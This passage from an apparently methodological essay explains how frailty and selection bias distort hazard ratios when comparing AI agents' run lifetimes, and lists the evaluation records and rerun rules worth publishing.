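The post also gives the single agent an 83% chance of finishing the job within ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. If jobs differ in difficulty and the hazard within each job is constant, the same curve implies a chance of about 56%, because an agent that fails a hard job will probably fail it again.

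Some of the post's other arguments don't depend on the hazard. The post estimates that 140 hours of coordination work would reduce ten agents' chance of success to 0.5%. It also estimates that splitting an 80-hour job into eight parts, with a person checking each one, would roughly halve the cost before coordination, because a failed part can be redone on its own. An operator could test the disputed step by copying runs halfway through a job and having fresh agents finish half of the copies.

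### Comparing two agents

Selection can also make a difference between agents seem to shrink. Suppose agent A's runs have a mean failure rate of 0.02 a day and agent B's have 0.04. Each run has a constant hazard, and both agents have gamma frailty with variance 1. B's pooled hazard is twice A's on day 0, but by day 100 it is 0.008 against A's 0.0067, a ratio of 1.2.

No run has changed, but B has lost 80% of its runs and A has lost 67%, so B's survivors are a more select group. Their average frailty is 0.2, compared with 0.33 for A's. Someone looking only at the hazards might conclude that B had learned from experience during its runs and almost caught up with A.

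Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, give the formula for gamma frailty. If the hazards within runs differ by a constant factor ρ, the ratio of the pooled hazards at time t is

ρ × (1 + vH)/(1 + vρH),

where v is the frailty variance and H is the risk that an average run of the better agent has accumulated by then. In the example, ρ is 2 and H is 2, which gives 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. As H grows, the ratio approaches 1 however different the agents are.

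This affects the Cox model, the standard regression for comparing lifetimes, which usually summarises the difference as a single hazard ratio. Jeong (2026), in *Recovering the Target Hazard Ratio Under Nonproportional Hazards*, simulated medical trials with 500 patients per group and a treatment that halved everyone's hazard, so the true ratio was 0.5. With frailty variances of about 0.7, 1.2 and 1.8, the median estimates were 0.62, 0.72 and 0.79. Adding a gamma frailty term improved them to 0.54, 0.60 and 0.69. A lognormal term helped much less because the simulated frailty followed a gamma distribution.

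Jeong proposes simulating survival curves for many candidate hazard ratios and choosing the ratio whose curves best enclose the observed ones. In his tests, this recovered the true ratio reasonably well. But the method assumes that the treatment multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout, so it can't be used to find out whether one agent learns faster than another.

The narrowing can be temporary. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes a trial in which half the patients have a hidden risk factor that makes their hazard five times as high, and treatment halves the hazard in both groups. At the rates the paper uses, the overall hazard ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, then returns to 0.5 once almost all the remaining patients are low-risk. An agent's lead could shrink and recover in the same way even if no run's hazard changed.

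Bartlett and colleagues defend the hazard ratio as a valid description of a treatment's effect on a population, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect on each member. 1.2 is the right ratio for an operator choosing between a run of A and a run of B that have both survived to day 100, but it is not evidence that B's runs improved.

A single ratio from a Cox model also depends on when observation stops, so two laboratories that end their simulations on different days could publish different ratios for the same agents. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing survival at chosen times instead. In the example, 63% of A's runs and 45% of B's are still going on day 30, and 33% and 20% on day 100. These figures are the same whether selection or learning produced the curves, and an operator starting a new run can use them to estimate how likely it is to last that long.

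Comparing failure times also works well. Half of A's runs have failed by day 50 and 80% by day 200, while B reaches the same percentages by days 25 and 100. The ratio is 2 at every percentage because doubling a constant hazard halves a run's expected lifetime, whatever its frailty. Accelerated failure time models, one of the alternatives that Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda examine, estimate this kind of ratio.

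When two agents have the same frailty distribution, frailty makes real differences between their hazards look smaller and harder to detect, but it cannot create a difference if their hazards are identical. If one agent's runs vary more in frailty than the other's, their pooled hazards can differ or cross even when their average risk on day 0 is the same.

### What to publish

A published average or hazard ratio rarely lets a reader redo any of these calculations. The table lists the records that would.

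| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Failure time of every run, with the definition of failure and the unit of time | Survival curves, remaining lifetimes and comparisons at any chosen day |
| Time of and reason for every cut-off | Correct handling of censored runs |
| Task and world seed of every run | Separating differences between runs from differences between tasks or worlds |
| Start date, model version and scaffold version | Detecting differences between batches |
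| Outcome of every repeated attempt | Estimating pass^k and the value of retries |
| Notes and checkpoints saved on fixed days | Copying runs later to test for learning |

Results for each task can show differences that an average hides. *Bank-World* (2026) gives agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks and reports how many tasks each agent passed on none, some or all of the attempts. In one setting, the Gemini agent passed 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while the Opus agent passed 17 at least once and 6 on all eight. According to the benchmark paper, pass^k is the chance that k new attempts all succeed only if attempts are independent and the agent's configuration stays fixed. The start dates and versions help a reader check whether the configuration stayed fixed.

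A report also needs a rule for reruns, because rerunning only some failures changes the results. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, records infrastructure failures separately from agent failures. It repeats an attempt only if an infrastructure failure invalidated it, using the same task and seed, and keeps every retry in the record. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets count as failures. If a task remains unavailable, the paper treats the evaluation as incomplete rather than leaving the task out of the average.

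Anyone who publishes a monitor for stopping runs should also report how well it distinguishes successful from failed runs of the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend comparing the monitor's stopping rule with both random stopping and letting every run continue, because a rule can beat random stopping and still waste tokens.
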